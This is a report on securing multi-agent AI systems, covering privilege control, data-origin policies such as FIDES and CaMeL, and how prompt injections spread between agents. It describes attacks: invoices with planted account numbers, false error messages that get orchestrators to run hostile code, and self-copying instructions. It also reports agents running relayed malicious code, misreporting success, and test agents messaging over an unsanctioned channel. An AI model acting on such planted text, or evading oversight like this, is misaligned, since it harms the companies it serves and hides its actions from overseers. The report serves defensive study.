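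The proof's first assumption fails in some products that people already use. The open-source assistant OpenClaw has a central program, the gateway, that manages sessions, routes messages, holds the connections to chat services and provides a control page. Users can extend OpenClaw with plugins, which run in the same process as the gateway and therefore inherit its privileges, as Li and colleagues point out.

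Suppose the company built its invoice assistant this way and added a plugin to read scanned bills. The plugin only needs to turn an image into text, but it can do whatever the gateway can do. A malicious plugin could use the gateway's connections directly, without manipulating the model, and so bypass any policy on the model's tool calls. If the checking code ran in the same process, the plugin might be able to change that code too.

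OpenClaw can send different accounts or contacts to different agents, each with its own sessions and workspace. This separation would help if one agent were hijacked, but it doesn't restrict a plugin that runs in the gateway. The usual remedy is to run each plugin as a separate process with only the permissions it needs, and to require it to request anything else from the gateway. The plugin for scanned bills would then receive an image and return text, with no connection to the bank.

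Progent has a milder version of the same problem. People can install it without changing their agent by sending the agent's traffic through a proxy, but the proxy cannot check the agent's built-in tools because calls to them never pass through it. Developers can cover those tools by adding a few lines of code to the agent. A company buying any such control should therefore first ask which actions can bypass it.

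### Policies are hard to write

Li and colleagues warn that fine-grained permissions can look more secure than they are, because the policies become too complex to specify, check and maintain. A company with 20 agents that each have 15 tools must decide on 300 agent-tool pairs before it considers what inputs each tool may receive. Joshi and colleagues admit that their approach needs people who understand both governance and formal logic, which few teams have.

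Grouping agents into roles reduces the work. If the 20 agents fit into five roles, the company has 75 combinations to decide on. It can also set limits from logs instead of choosing them by hand. In RATION's tests on AgentDyn, attack success rates stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 per cent whether the thresholds were set at the 80th percentile, the 95th or the highest value seen. Using a model to write a first draft of the policy also saves effort, provided that the model sees only the user's request at that stage and that someone tests the result. The company could keep a list of payments that the policy must allow and others that it must block, and check the policy against it after every change.

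How hard the rules are to write also depends on the agent's job. A general assistant may get any request, so no one can write its policy in advance. The invoice assistant does the same few things every Friday, and an accountant could describe them in an afternoon. On ASB, one of the benchmarks in Progent's tests, 3.9 per cent of attacks succeeded under rules written by a model, and none succeeded under rules written by hand. The researchers knew which tools to trust, but a company that runs its own payments knows that too.

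### People stop reading the requests

All these systems sometimes ask a person to approve an action, so the warning by Li and colleagues about careless approval applies to them all. Li and colleagues cite no measurements, but their warning is plausible. Zhang and Zhang describe the two extremes. Asking before every protected action gives the user the most control but also the most interruptions, while granting full access for a whole session avoids the interruptions, but the decision is never revisited.

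Most of the replies propose asking the user less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of policy revisions were expansions that needed approval. The attack success rate stayed at 1.0 per cent even when all of these were approved automatically, which suggests that a careless user need not do much harm, at least against fixed attacks. RATION's developers suggest showing the user which limit the agent reached and by how much, and using the 99th percentile instead of the 95th where interruptions are disruptive. Li and colleagues add that the agent could regularly summarise what it has done. A summary would help the clerk notice a pattern, but only after the money had gone.

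A risk budget alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the invoice assistant makes 50 payments of $2,000 on a Friday, each with an expected loss of $4, and the count restarts whenever a person approves one. With a budget of $10, the clerk is asked about every third payment, 16 in all. With a budget of $100, the clerk is asked only about the twenty-sixth payment, which is no more suspicious than the others, and up to $50,000 can leave the account between questions.

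The clerk would do better with a question about the right payment. Say that 49 of the accounts match the supplier records and that a payment to one of these has a 0.01 per cent chance of being wrong. Together they use up

49 × 0.0001 × $2,000 = $9.80

They fit within the original budget of $10. The fiftieth bill gives a new account number, so its expected loss is $100 and the code holds it. The clerk gets one question that Friday and has time to phone the supplier, using a number from the company's records. An attribute-based rule that required asking the clerk whenever the account differed from the record would have held the same payment without any estimate of risk.

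## Policies that track where data came from

An account number doesn't show who supplied it. In one of Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests, a user asked a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. AutoDojo had rewritten the bill so that the attacker's account appeared among ordinary payment details, with no sentence that read like a command. The PIGuard filter let the file through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. A role-based rule would have allowed the payment, because the agent had permission to make payments and used the right tool.

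In information-flow control, ordinary code labels each piece of data by its origin or secrecy, keeps the label attached when an agent copies or combines data, and restricts the actions that labelled data may influence. A company could then require that the account number in a transfer never come from mail sent from outside the company, without listing every correct number.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

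Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this idea to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data has a trust label (trusted or untrusted) and a secrecy label (public or secret). The labels have an order:

trusted ⊑ untrusted, and public ⊑ secret

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from left to right. Trusted data can safely go where untrusted data is acceptable, and public data can go where secret data is acceptable, but not the reverse. Any two labels also have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both. Dorothy Denning proposed ordering security labels in this way, as a lattice, in 1976. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join:

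(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted, and one secret ingredient makes it secret.

Secrecy labels can also list the people who may read something. Suppose finance and the supplier may read a bill, while finance and the warehouse may read the purchase order. A report based on both may go only to people on both lists:

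{finance, supplier} ∩ {finance, warehouse} = {finance}

The code would therefore block an attempt to email that report to the supplier.

In the invoice attack, the trust label follows the false account number through all three agents.

| Step | What happens to the account number | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| The mail tool returns the bill | It arrives in text from an outsider | Untrusted |
| The research sub-agent writes its report | It appears beside data from the purchase order | Untrusted, like the rest of the report |
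| The orchestrator passes on the details | It appears in a new message | Untrusted |
| The payments sub-agent requests a transfer | It becomes an input to the transfer tool | Untrusted, so the code blocks the payment |

The label would also persist if the attacker first got the supplier's record changed. Costa and colleagues' design labels the data that tools write to storage, so the new number would still be labeled untrusted when the agent looked it up. This works only if the company's database stores the labels.

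Tracking data through a language model is much cruder than through ordinary code. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the output, so Costa and colleagues label the output with the join of all the labels in the prompt. Once an agent has read an outside email, everything it generates is untrusted, including its choice of tools. A ban on untrusted payments would then stop every payment, like the mandatory rule on outside mail. CaMeL and FIDES try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

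### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, introduced CaMeL with nine colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how the parts fit together. If the company replaced its three agents with a single CaMeL agent, a Friday's payments might go like this:

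1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools. It sees no email.
2. It writes a short Python program that fetches the bills, extracts each supplier's name and invoice amount, looks up the supplier's account in the company's records, and makes the payment.
3. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs it line by line. When the program needs something from a bill, the interpreter gives the bill to the reading model, which has no tools.
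4. The interpreter stores the reading model's answers as variables and records where each came from. The planning model never sees their contents.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the inputs against the company's policy. It makes the transfer only if the policy allows it.

If a bill contains a planted instruction to email the company's contracts to a stranger, the instruction reaches only the model that reads the bill, which cannot send email. The program has no step for sending contracts, and text in the bill cannot add one.

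This separation would not stop the basic invoice attack without step 5. If the planning model wrote a program that copied the account number from the bill, the interpreter would run it and send the payment to the attacker. The company also needs a policy on where the account number may come from.

Such a policy is harder to write than it looks because the program looks up the account using a supplier's name from the bill. Under the joining rule, the returned account is untrusted too, since an outsider's text influenced which record the tool returned. The company therefore has to make an exception, called an endorsement, for accounts from its own records. An attacker could then make the assistant pay the wrong approved supplier but could not introduce a new account. A second check, such as matching the amount and supplier to an open purchase order, would limit payments to the wrong supplier.

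### How FIDES differs

FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planning model can choose each step after seeing the result of the last. It hides only data that would worsen the label of the prompt. For example, if the company trusts the sender addresses and dates from its mail server, the planning model can see them, but it sees only a variable name in place of each email's text. The model can pass that variable to a tool without reading the text.

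The planning model can also send a variable to a separate model that has no tools and restrict the form of its answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry created if any recent email contains a meeting request. The separate model may answer only yes or no, and the planning model uses that answer to decide what to do. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer but could not put new instructions into it.

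Costa and colleagues add the type of answer to its label because some types can carry more information than others. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. If the company has 50 approved suppliers and the answer must be one of their names, it carries at most

log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits

Free text has no such limit. A company could let the transfer tool accept a choice from the approved list but not a free-text account number. This would be a more precise form of the endorsement that CaMeL's policy needed. The researchers left enforced answer types out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so those tests provide little evidence about this feature.

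If the planning model opens a variable containing free text, the whole prompt becomes untrusted and the policy can block later payments. FIDES gives the model more freedom than CaMeL, but carelessly opening a variable can leave it unable to finish the task.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one of the benchmark's strongest fixed attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, the researchers found no real breaches of either agent. AgentDojo's scoring code counted 3 successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them by hand and judged that none was a real breach. The checks provided the security, and hiding data mainly helped the agent stay useful.

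| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The figures are the shares of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack. Many banking failures were intended, because the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Others came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks.

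These tests gave FIDES a considerable advantage. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so every attack had the right label. A company using FIDES has to decide which fields an outsider might control before it knows where attacks will appear.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84 per cent without a defence, according to its developers' figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No attacks within its threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

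Ma and colleagues found a much higher cost when they tested CaMeL with other models in 2026. They used the CaMeL developers' code and policies in the banking, Slack and travel environments.

| Model | Utility without a defence | Utility with CaMeL | AutoDojo's success rate against CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
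| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

AutoDojo did about as badly against CaMeL as the fixed attack did. Every success came in the travel environment, and none of the 144 banking cases succeeded on any of the five models. This is good evidence that rewording a planted text does little against a defence that checks where data came from. But AutoDojo's attacker has no information about which defence it faces and gets only six rewrites, so the test doesn't show how CaMeL would fare against someone who studied its policies.

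Stronger models seem to lose less performance when they have to write the whole plan in advance. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They used no data policies, so the whole reduction came from the fixed plan.

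### Tasks that need a new plan halfway through

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences with a fixed plan look more practical than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool's output, compared with all 60 in their own benchmark, released in February. These 60 tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice at an online checkout to log in first.

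On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attacks succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3 per cent of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.0 per cent. Because CaMeL completed no tasks, the lack of successful attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to CaMeL's planning model writing the program before anyone knows what the task will require. That is plausible, though a score of exactly zero on every model may also reflect the setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of each tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well, because the planning model writes code to process that output without seeing it. Ma and colleagues chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because each environment would need its own extensive policies. *Evolution Under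 Fire* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of one of its benchmarks because CaMeL's interpreter and policies do not fit that benchmark's standard connection to a model. A company adopting CaMeL would have to do similar work for each new set of tools.

The main comparisons in AgentDyn and AutoDojo did not include FIDES. FIDES can replan, which should help with such tasks, but its policy would still block many actions that depend on a stranger's text.

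ROPE, a 2026 defence, is narrower and reduces utility less. It tracks the origin of each sensitive input to a tool, such as a payee, and blocks the call if the value comes from untrusted content. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, utility fell from 46.7 to 43.3 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7 to 25.0 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. AutoDojo succeeded in 2.9 per cent of cases with GPT-4o-mini. Several of the researchers also developed ROPE, so these results need independent confirmation, but they suggest that tracking origins need not make an agent useless on tasks without a fixed plan.

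Another way to recover flexibility is to estimate which parts of the prompt influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) tested this method on AgentDojo with a policy like that of FIDES, and the policy blocked all 34 of the attackers' tool calls. With only 34 cases, the true failure rate could still be nearly 9 per cent. The method kept the right label for almost all of the links between planted text and attack, but because it relies on estimates, it loses the guarantee that comes with keeping every label.

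### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can call tools only as set out in a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still select a path through that program. For example, if the program pays urgent bills at once and leaves the rest until Friday, an attacker can mark a bill as urgent but cannot add a step to the program.

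A policy extends this protection to the data in each call if the labels are correct and the interpreter works as intended. The guarantee covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent includes untrusted data in its instructions to another, even if each agent meets the definition on its own.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, the effects an outsider can see don't depend on the secret data. The secrets can still affect which steps the agent takes, and this can leak information indirectly through what computer scientists call a side channel. For example, if the assistant emails a supplier only when the company's cash balance is too low to pay, the supplier can learn something about the balance even if the email doesn't mention it.

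Preventing all such leaks would require barring the agent from almost any publicly visible action after it reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. CaMeL also has side channels, and its developers demonstrated two. According to Narisetty and colleagues, one leaked information through an indirect dependency and the other through errors that an attacker could trigger.

A policy that tracks where data came from can still let false content through. In FIDES, a policy might let an agent send its manager a summary of outside emails as long as the recipient is trusted. A malicious email could make the summary empty or misleading without breaking that rule. CaMeL explicitly excludes such harm from its goals. Similarly, a supplier could inflate the amount on a genuine bill sent to the invoice assistant. Labels would show only that the amount came from the supplier, so the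 company would need a purchase order to discover that it was wrong.

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in untrusted text. If finance tells the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requires, code that blocks untrusted instructions also blocks the job. AutoDojo's attacks worked best on vague requests like this. Asking the user to approve each action would let the job continue, but would bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

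Both designs also depend on someone assigning the first labels correctly. If a clerk copies text from a supplier's email into a request, the system wrongly treats that text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES also trusts data that someone forgot to label.

### The June 2026 review

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs that enforce security outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and the privilege-control system Progent. Most of the main security figures for these designs came from attacks written before the defence existed. Filters and specially trained models did well in similar tests before Nasr and colleagues broke them with adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues found no standard, independent protocol for testing defences outside the model against an attacker who knows how they work.

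The review does not show that these defences fail. Its abstract wrongly says that they had all been tested only on static benchmarks, although the main text notes that Progent's developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The review team then ran its own adaptive test of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to fool it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The team cautions that rewording the attack to fool Progent may have made it less persuasive to the agent.

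Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of this kind, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Their main criticism still holds for CaMeL and FIDES. AutoDojo has since independently tested CaMeL against adaptive attacks, but not against an attacker who knows the policy. The review proposes that such an attacker try to reword planted text, forge origin labels, persuade users to approve harmful actions, and exploit side channels. None of these methods requires breaking the code that enforces the policy.

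Policies that track the source of data will probably hold up better than filters, because rewording a text does not change which mailbox it came from. Their likely weak points are wrong labels, careless exceptions and harmful actions that the policy permits. A benchmark of reworded text hardly tests these.

### Choosing where to accept the lost flexibility

A general assistant that shops, fixes software and answers mail would be much less useful under a fixed plan. The invoice assistant would lose less, because its work is predictable and a planning model could write most of the program without reading a bill. The main task it would refuse is paying an account that appears only in an email, and a person should check those payments anyway.

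A standard that required CaMeL or FIDES by name would therefore be a mistake. It would impose a large loss of utility on some products and might exclude better designs. But a standard could already require the following for any agent that pays, deletes or sends things:

- Code outside the model checks every such action.
- The developer lists which inputs to each tool must have a trusted origin, and treats unlabelled data as untrusted.
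- The developer documents every exception that lets untrusted data affect an action, along with any known side channels.
- Test reports give utility on tasks that need replanning as well as on predictable ones, and show how often the agent asks a person for approval.
- Test reports describe the strongest attacker used and whether it knew the policy.

An auditor could check the first three requirements by examining the agent's code, tools and settings, without waiting for a better benchmark. The last two would make results easier to compare, but setting a pass mark for adaptive attacks would be premature because there is no agreed test.

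## How failures spread between agents

In the invoice attack, the false account number passes through two other agents before it reaches the payments sub-agent, which never reads the invoice. Dividing the work means the agent that reads strangers' mail has no access to the bank account, but it also creates new ways for mistakes and planted instructions to spread.

### What a second agent changes

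A single agent keeps the history of its task in one prompt. Sub-agents often have only part of that history, as Li and colleagues point out, and exchange results through shared workspaces, memory and tool outputs. A payments sub-agent might receive a supplier's name, an amount and an account number without the email they came from, so it could not notice anything suspicious in the email.

Developers build multi-agent systems to act on reports from other agents, because an orchestrator that checked every report would get little done. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent that picks the wrong customer number out of a conversation and passes it on. The next agent treats the number as valid and retrieves the wrong customer's account. A single agent could at least have checked the number against the conversation before using it.

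One agent can also trigger another's actions without sending it a request. Suppose the research sub-agent saves checked bills in a shared folder, and the payments sub-agent pays any bill that appears there. Anyone who can get a file into the folder can then cause a payment. Li and colleagues warned NIST about this kind of implicit delegation. Token exchange would not record it, because the payments sub-agent uses its own standing permission to pay and the folder doesn't show whose request the file belongs to.

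### Escalation through a stronger peer

An agent with few permissions can sometimes get a more powerful one to act for it. The research sub-agent cannot transfer money, but a planted instruction could make it report that a payment to a supplier had failed and that the bank had supplied a replacement account. The orchestrator would treat this as information about the task and tell the payments sub-agent to send the money to the new account. Each agent would stay within its own permissions, and the payments sub-agent would be the confused deputy.

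*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this kind of attack on three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A user asked the system to read a file or web page that contained a false error message. The sub-agent that read it reported the error, and the orchestrator looked for a way around it. If the attack worked, this led another sub-agent to run the attacker's code. The researchers replaced that last step with a harmless marker to count successes safely.

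Each variant had ten runs. Averaged across models, a hostile web page succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the framework and orchestrator. This range is approximate because the averages for AutoGen are somewhat lower than its results for individual models imply. Three older prompt injection texts almost never worked on the same systems.

The researchers also asked the systems directly to run hostile code. The table compares those results with the web page attack on AutoGen, which they tested with three kinds of orchestrator.

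| Model | Ran hostile code when the user asked for it | Ran it after reading the hostile web page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58–73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 88–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 73–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 33–60% |

GPT-4o never ran the code when a user asked it to, yet systems built on it ran the code in most of the web page tests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust between agents, because the direct request was openly harmful and the relayed one looked like a repair. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) comes closer. Its researchers kept each agent's internal structure the same as in their other tests and had another agent request the malicious command. Every model ran it while still completing the task correctly. The researchers concluded that models seem to apply different security rules to other agents than to people or tools. Both studies tested models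 that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current products.

The failures that Triedman and colleagues describe may persist after the percentages are out of date, because they result from how the agents were connected. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write hostile code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment saying not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. Similarly, the invoice assistant's research sub-agent could note that an account number had changed, and the orchestrator could drop the note when it shortened the report.

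Even a model that examined every message carefully could not always tell whether its sender was entitled to send it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents arranged meetings for students and a professor. The models refused direct requests to lie, but a dishonest user could state something false as fact, such as that another meeting had been cancelled, and the user's agent would pass it on. The paper points out that an instructor's agent may be allowed to announce a new deadline when a student's agent is not. The wording of the announcement does not show whether the sender has that permission. A better model would still need to be told which agents may announce what, just as the payments sub-agent would need to know who may change a supplier's account.

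### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can also include in the planted text an instruction for each agent to copy that text into whatever it writes next. In the invoice assistant, the text would pass from the bill into the research report, then into the orchestrator's order to the payments sub-agent. If the assistant also confirmed payments by email, the text could reach other suppliers, whose own assistants might read it.

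An early system called Morris II showed that malicious instructions could spread between email assistants. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the first studies used attacks written by hand for particular applications, and these attacks did not persist from one session to the next.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested whether malicious instructions spread further between agents when they copy themselves. They passed documents through a line of agents, such as a reader, a summariser and an editor, running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions went further, though their success rate was about 20 per cent lower than when all agents shared the full history. For data theft with a shared history and more than three agents,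 the instructions that did not copy themselves worked better, probably because copying gave each agent an extra step to get right.

Newer models resist some of these attacks. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed an agent that had an idea to spread in a team of six working on a coding project. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. When the first agent could contact only one colleague, the idea often did not reach the rest of the team.

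A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, call the risk real but currently limited. The warning might help the invoice assistant less, because a request to quote a payment notice in all further correspondence looks like routine office work. An attacker could also develop texts against agents that had already received the warning.

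The ideas also changed as they spread. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their chat history after each meeting, keeping only their files. One message began as praise of American technological dominance and became, several agents later, concern for the Linux computers the agents ran on. In some chains, the share of agents that passed something on stayed about the same while the original idea faded. A count of infected agents can therefore exaggerate how far an attacker's goal has spread.

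### A simple model of spread

Suppose an agent with a planted instruction sends it to d other agents, and each of them passes it on with probability q. On average, one spreading agent then produces

q × d

new ones, and the spread grows if this number is above 1. With three recipients and a 40 per cent chance for each,

0.4 × 3 = 1.2

One spreading agent leads to an average of 1.2^10 ≈ 6 new ones in the tenth round. With two recipients instead of three, the product is 0.8, so the spread declines and the average in the tenth round is about 0.1.

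A forum or group chat has the opposite effect, because every agent reads every post. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) makes this point about simulated stock traders who share a forum, where d is the number of agents minus one. With 50 agents, d is 49, so an instruction needs a success rate of only about 2 per cent to spread.

These are averages, and a chain can die out by luck even when q × d is above 1. It dies out if each of the three recipients either fails to pass the instruction on or starts a chain that later dies out. If s is the probability of this, then

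s = (0.6 + 0.4 × s)³, which gives s ≈ 56%

More than half of the chains would end by themselves, though an attacker who can send another bill can start a new one.

The model assumes that there are always more clean agents to reach, so it suits large groups, such as the assistants of all the companies that bill each other, rather than the invoice assistant's three agents. It also assumes that q stays the same, but *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that reuse each other's saved skills, notes that agents may copy an attacker's original at a different rate from the versions other agents have written.

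Another omission is time. An agent that stays infected can pass the instruction on repeatedly. *AgentWorm* (2026) contains a model in which people clean up 5 per cent of infected agents in each cycle of interaction, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. If an infected agent converts only 0.1 others per cycle, it still converts

0.1 × 20 = 2

before someone resets it. A company that measured a single round would wrongly conclude that the spread was dying out.

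To estimate d, a company has to know which agents can reach each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel. Companies therefore need to verify isolation by testing it.

### Poisoned memory and shared files

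An attacker could use the first bill only to get the research sub-agent to save a note in shared memory saying that a certain supplier has changed banks. When that supplier sends a genuine bill a month later, the orchestrator would find the note, treat it as established company information, and send the payment to the attacker.

Whether an attack spreads can depend on what agents remember. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of up to 50 agents that talked in pairs. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. When the planted text raised its own rating, it reached every agent in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Without the higher rating, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

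The strongest test on current models is *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026). Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not contact each other. They only read and wrote files for their users, who passed the files on to other people. The researchers planted one hostile file in each of 36 simulated settings, such as a customer support office or a household, each with 3 to 12 assistants.

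For the attack to spread, an assistant had to store the instruction in its memory and later include it in an unrelated file. Another person's assistant then had to read that file and store the instruction too. The attacker also ran an outside service that restored the full text whenever an assistant sent it a new file. The researchers developed a separate attack text for each model and tested it on settings and goals they had not used in development. In the table, hop 1 is an assistant that reads the planted file, and hop 2 is one that picks up the instruction from the first assistant's work.

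| Model | Average share of assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs that reached hop 2 | Runs that reached hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

An assistant that read an infected file adopted the goal in 69 per cent of cases with Luna and in all cases with DeepSeek. Infected files made up only 18 to 55 per cent of clean assistants' reads, depending on the model, and this was the main limit on how far the goal spread.

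In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants running on Luna. Across the four models, assistants infected early on passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each. This is above the threshold of 1, but the number of infected assistants grew steadily by about one every two time steps, much more slowly than repeated multiplication would suggest. Just over half of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. In one run with DeepSeek, a single file led to 22 of the 30 infections and kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. The simple model counts only agents, so it cannot represent such a file.

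Several features of the test favoured the attacker. All the assistants in each simulation ran on the same model, and the researchers had tailored the attack to it. The main attack also needed the assistants to send files to an unknown server, which a company could forbid. Without that server, the attack text degraded as assistants paraphrased it. The assistants ran on OpenClaw with its default settings, which allow connections to unknown servers and do not screen what goes into memory.

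These results look worse than those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found some recent models immune to harmful ideas. The goals may explain part of the difference. Those in the September study ranged from preferring a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software, and a model has little reason to resist a soft drink preference. Effort probably matters too. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find a text that spread reliably on Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, when the attack was reaching hop 2 about a fifth of the time. The attack on Luna had a similarly low success rate at that stage, so the Grok result is weak evidence of resistance.

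### Cascades without an attacker

Failures can also spread between agents without an attacker. Suppose the bank's payment service is slow. The payments sub-agent gets no answer in time and reports a failure, although the transfer went through. The orchestrator orders the payment again, and the supplier receives the money twice.

Retries also multiply as they pass through the layers of a system. If the orchestrator, the payments sub-agent and the transfer tool each try three times before giving up, one payment can produce

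3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests

With 50 bills, a service that was already struggling could receive up to 1,350 requests. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which one failed component causes other agents to stall, produce errors or retry in loops that put more load on shared systems.

Ordinary software can also make duplicate payments, and payment systems often guard against them by recognising a repeated reference number. But when an agent replans after a failure, it may write a new request with a different reference or split the amount in two, and the bank then has no simple way to recognise the repeat.

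Delay can disrupt a group of agents even when nothing has failed. In the meeting experiments behind *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, agents began writing replies before seeing the latest message. As a result, new proposals kept arriving, and although each could be sensible by itself, the group did not settle on a time.

A cascade may also start with one bad agent and continue through ones that work correctly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* distinguishes infection, in which each agent takes up the hostile instruction, from cases where correctly working agents amplify something false in their shared surroundings. In a market, they might react to a price that a compromised agent has moved. In the company, one agent might wrongly mark a supplier as unreliable. Others would hold the supplier's bills, and the unpaid bills could look like further evidence of a dispute. Defences inside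 each agent don't help in these cases, because the later agents have not been hijacked.

The evidence for cascades is thinner than for the other three mechanisms. It consists mostly of engineering analysis and hypothetical cases, and none of these sources measures how often cascades occur in deployed systems.

### Finding the cause and cleaning up

When a single agent makes a bad payment, an investigator can start with one history of what it read and did. Li and colleagues warn that with several agents, the path to a decision can run through messages, stored files and retries. For example, the logs of a payments sub-agent and the orchestrator might lead back to a research sub-agent whose prompt may contain only a note that another agent saved a month earlier, so no single log would fully explain the payment.

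Records of human approval may not help much either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an approval screen can show what one agent intends to do while hiding that a second will call a payment service and a third will change a financial database. A company could then prove that a clerk pressed "approve" but not what the clerk had agreed to.

Stopping the agents doesn't complete the clean-up. If the company resets the research sub-agent but leaves the false note in shared memory, the sub-agent may read it again. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one line of infections paused for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because infected files were still in circulation. A month without new infections therefore doesn't prove that the problem is over. Copies may also have reached other companies whose systems the victim can't search.

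A scanner could help find any infected memories that remain. In the same study, an off-the-shelf classifier caught every infected memory produced by the main attack text, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The attacker had not tried to evade the classifier, so its perfect detection rate may not hold against one who does.

Restoring an old backup of the memory would remove the note, along with every genuine change since the backup. Li and colleagues also warn that recovery mechanisms may repeat earlier actions or apply old results to a situation that has changed. For example, an assistant restored to last Friday's state might have no record of 50 bills it has paid since then and pay them all again.

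## What guidance exists for designing multi-agent systems

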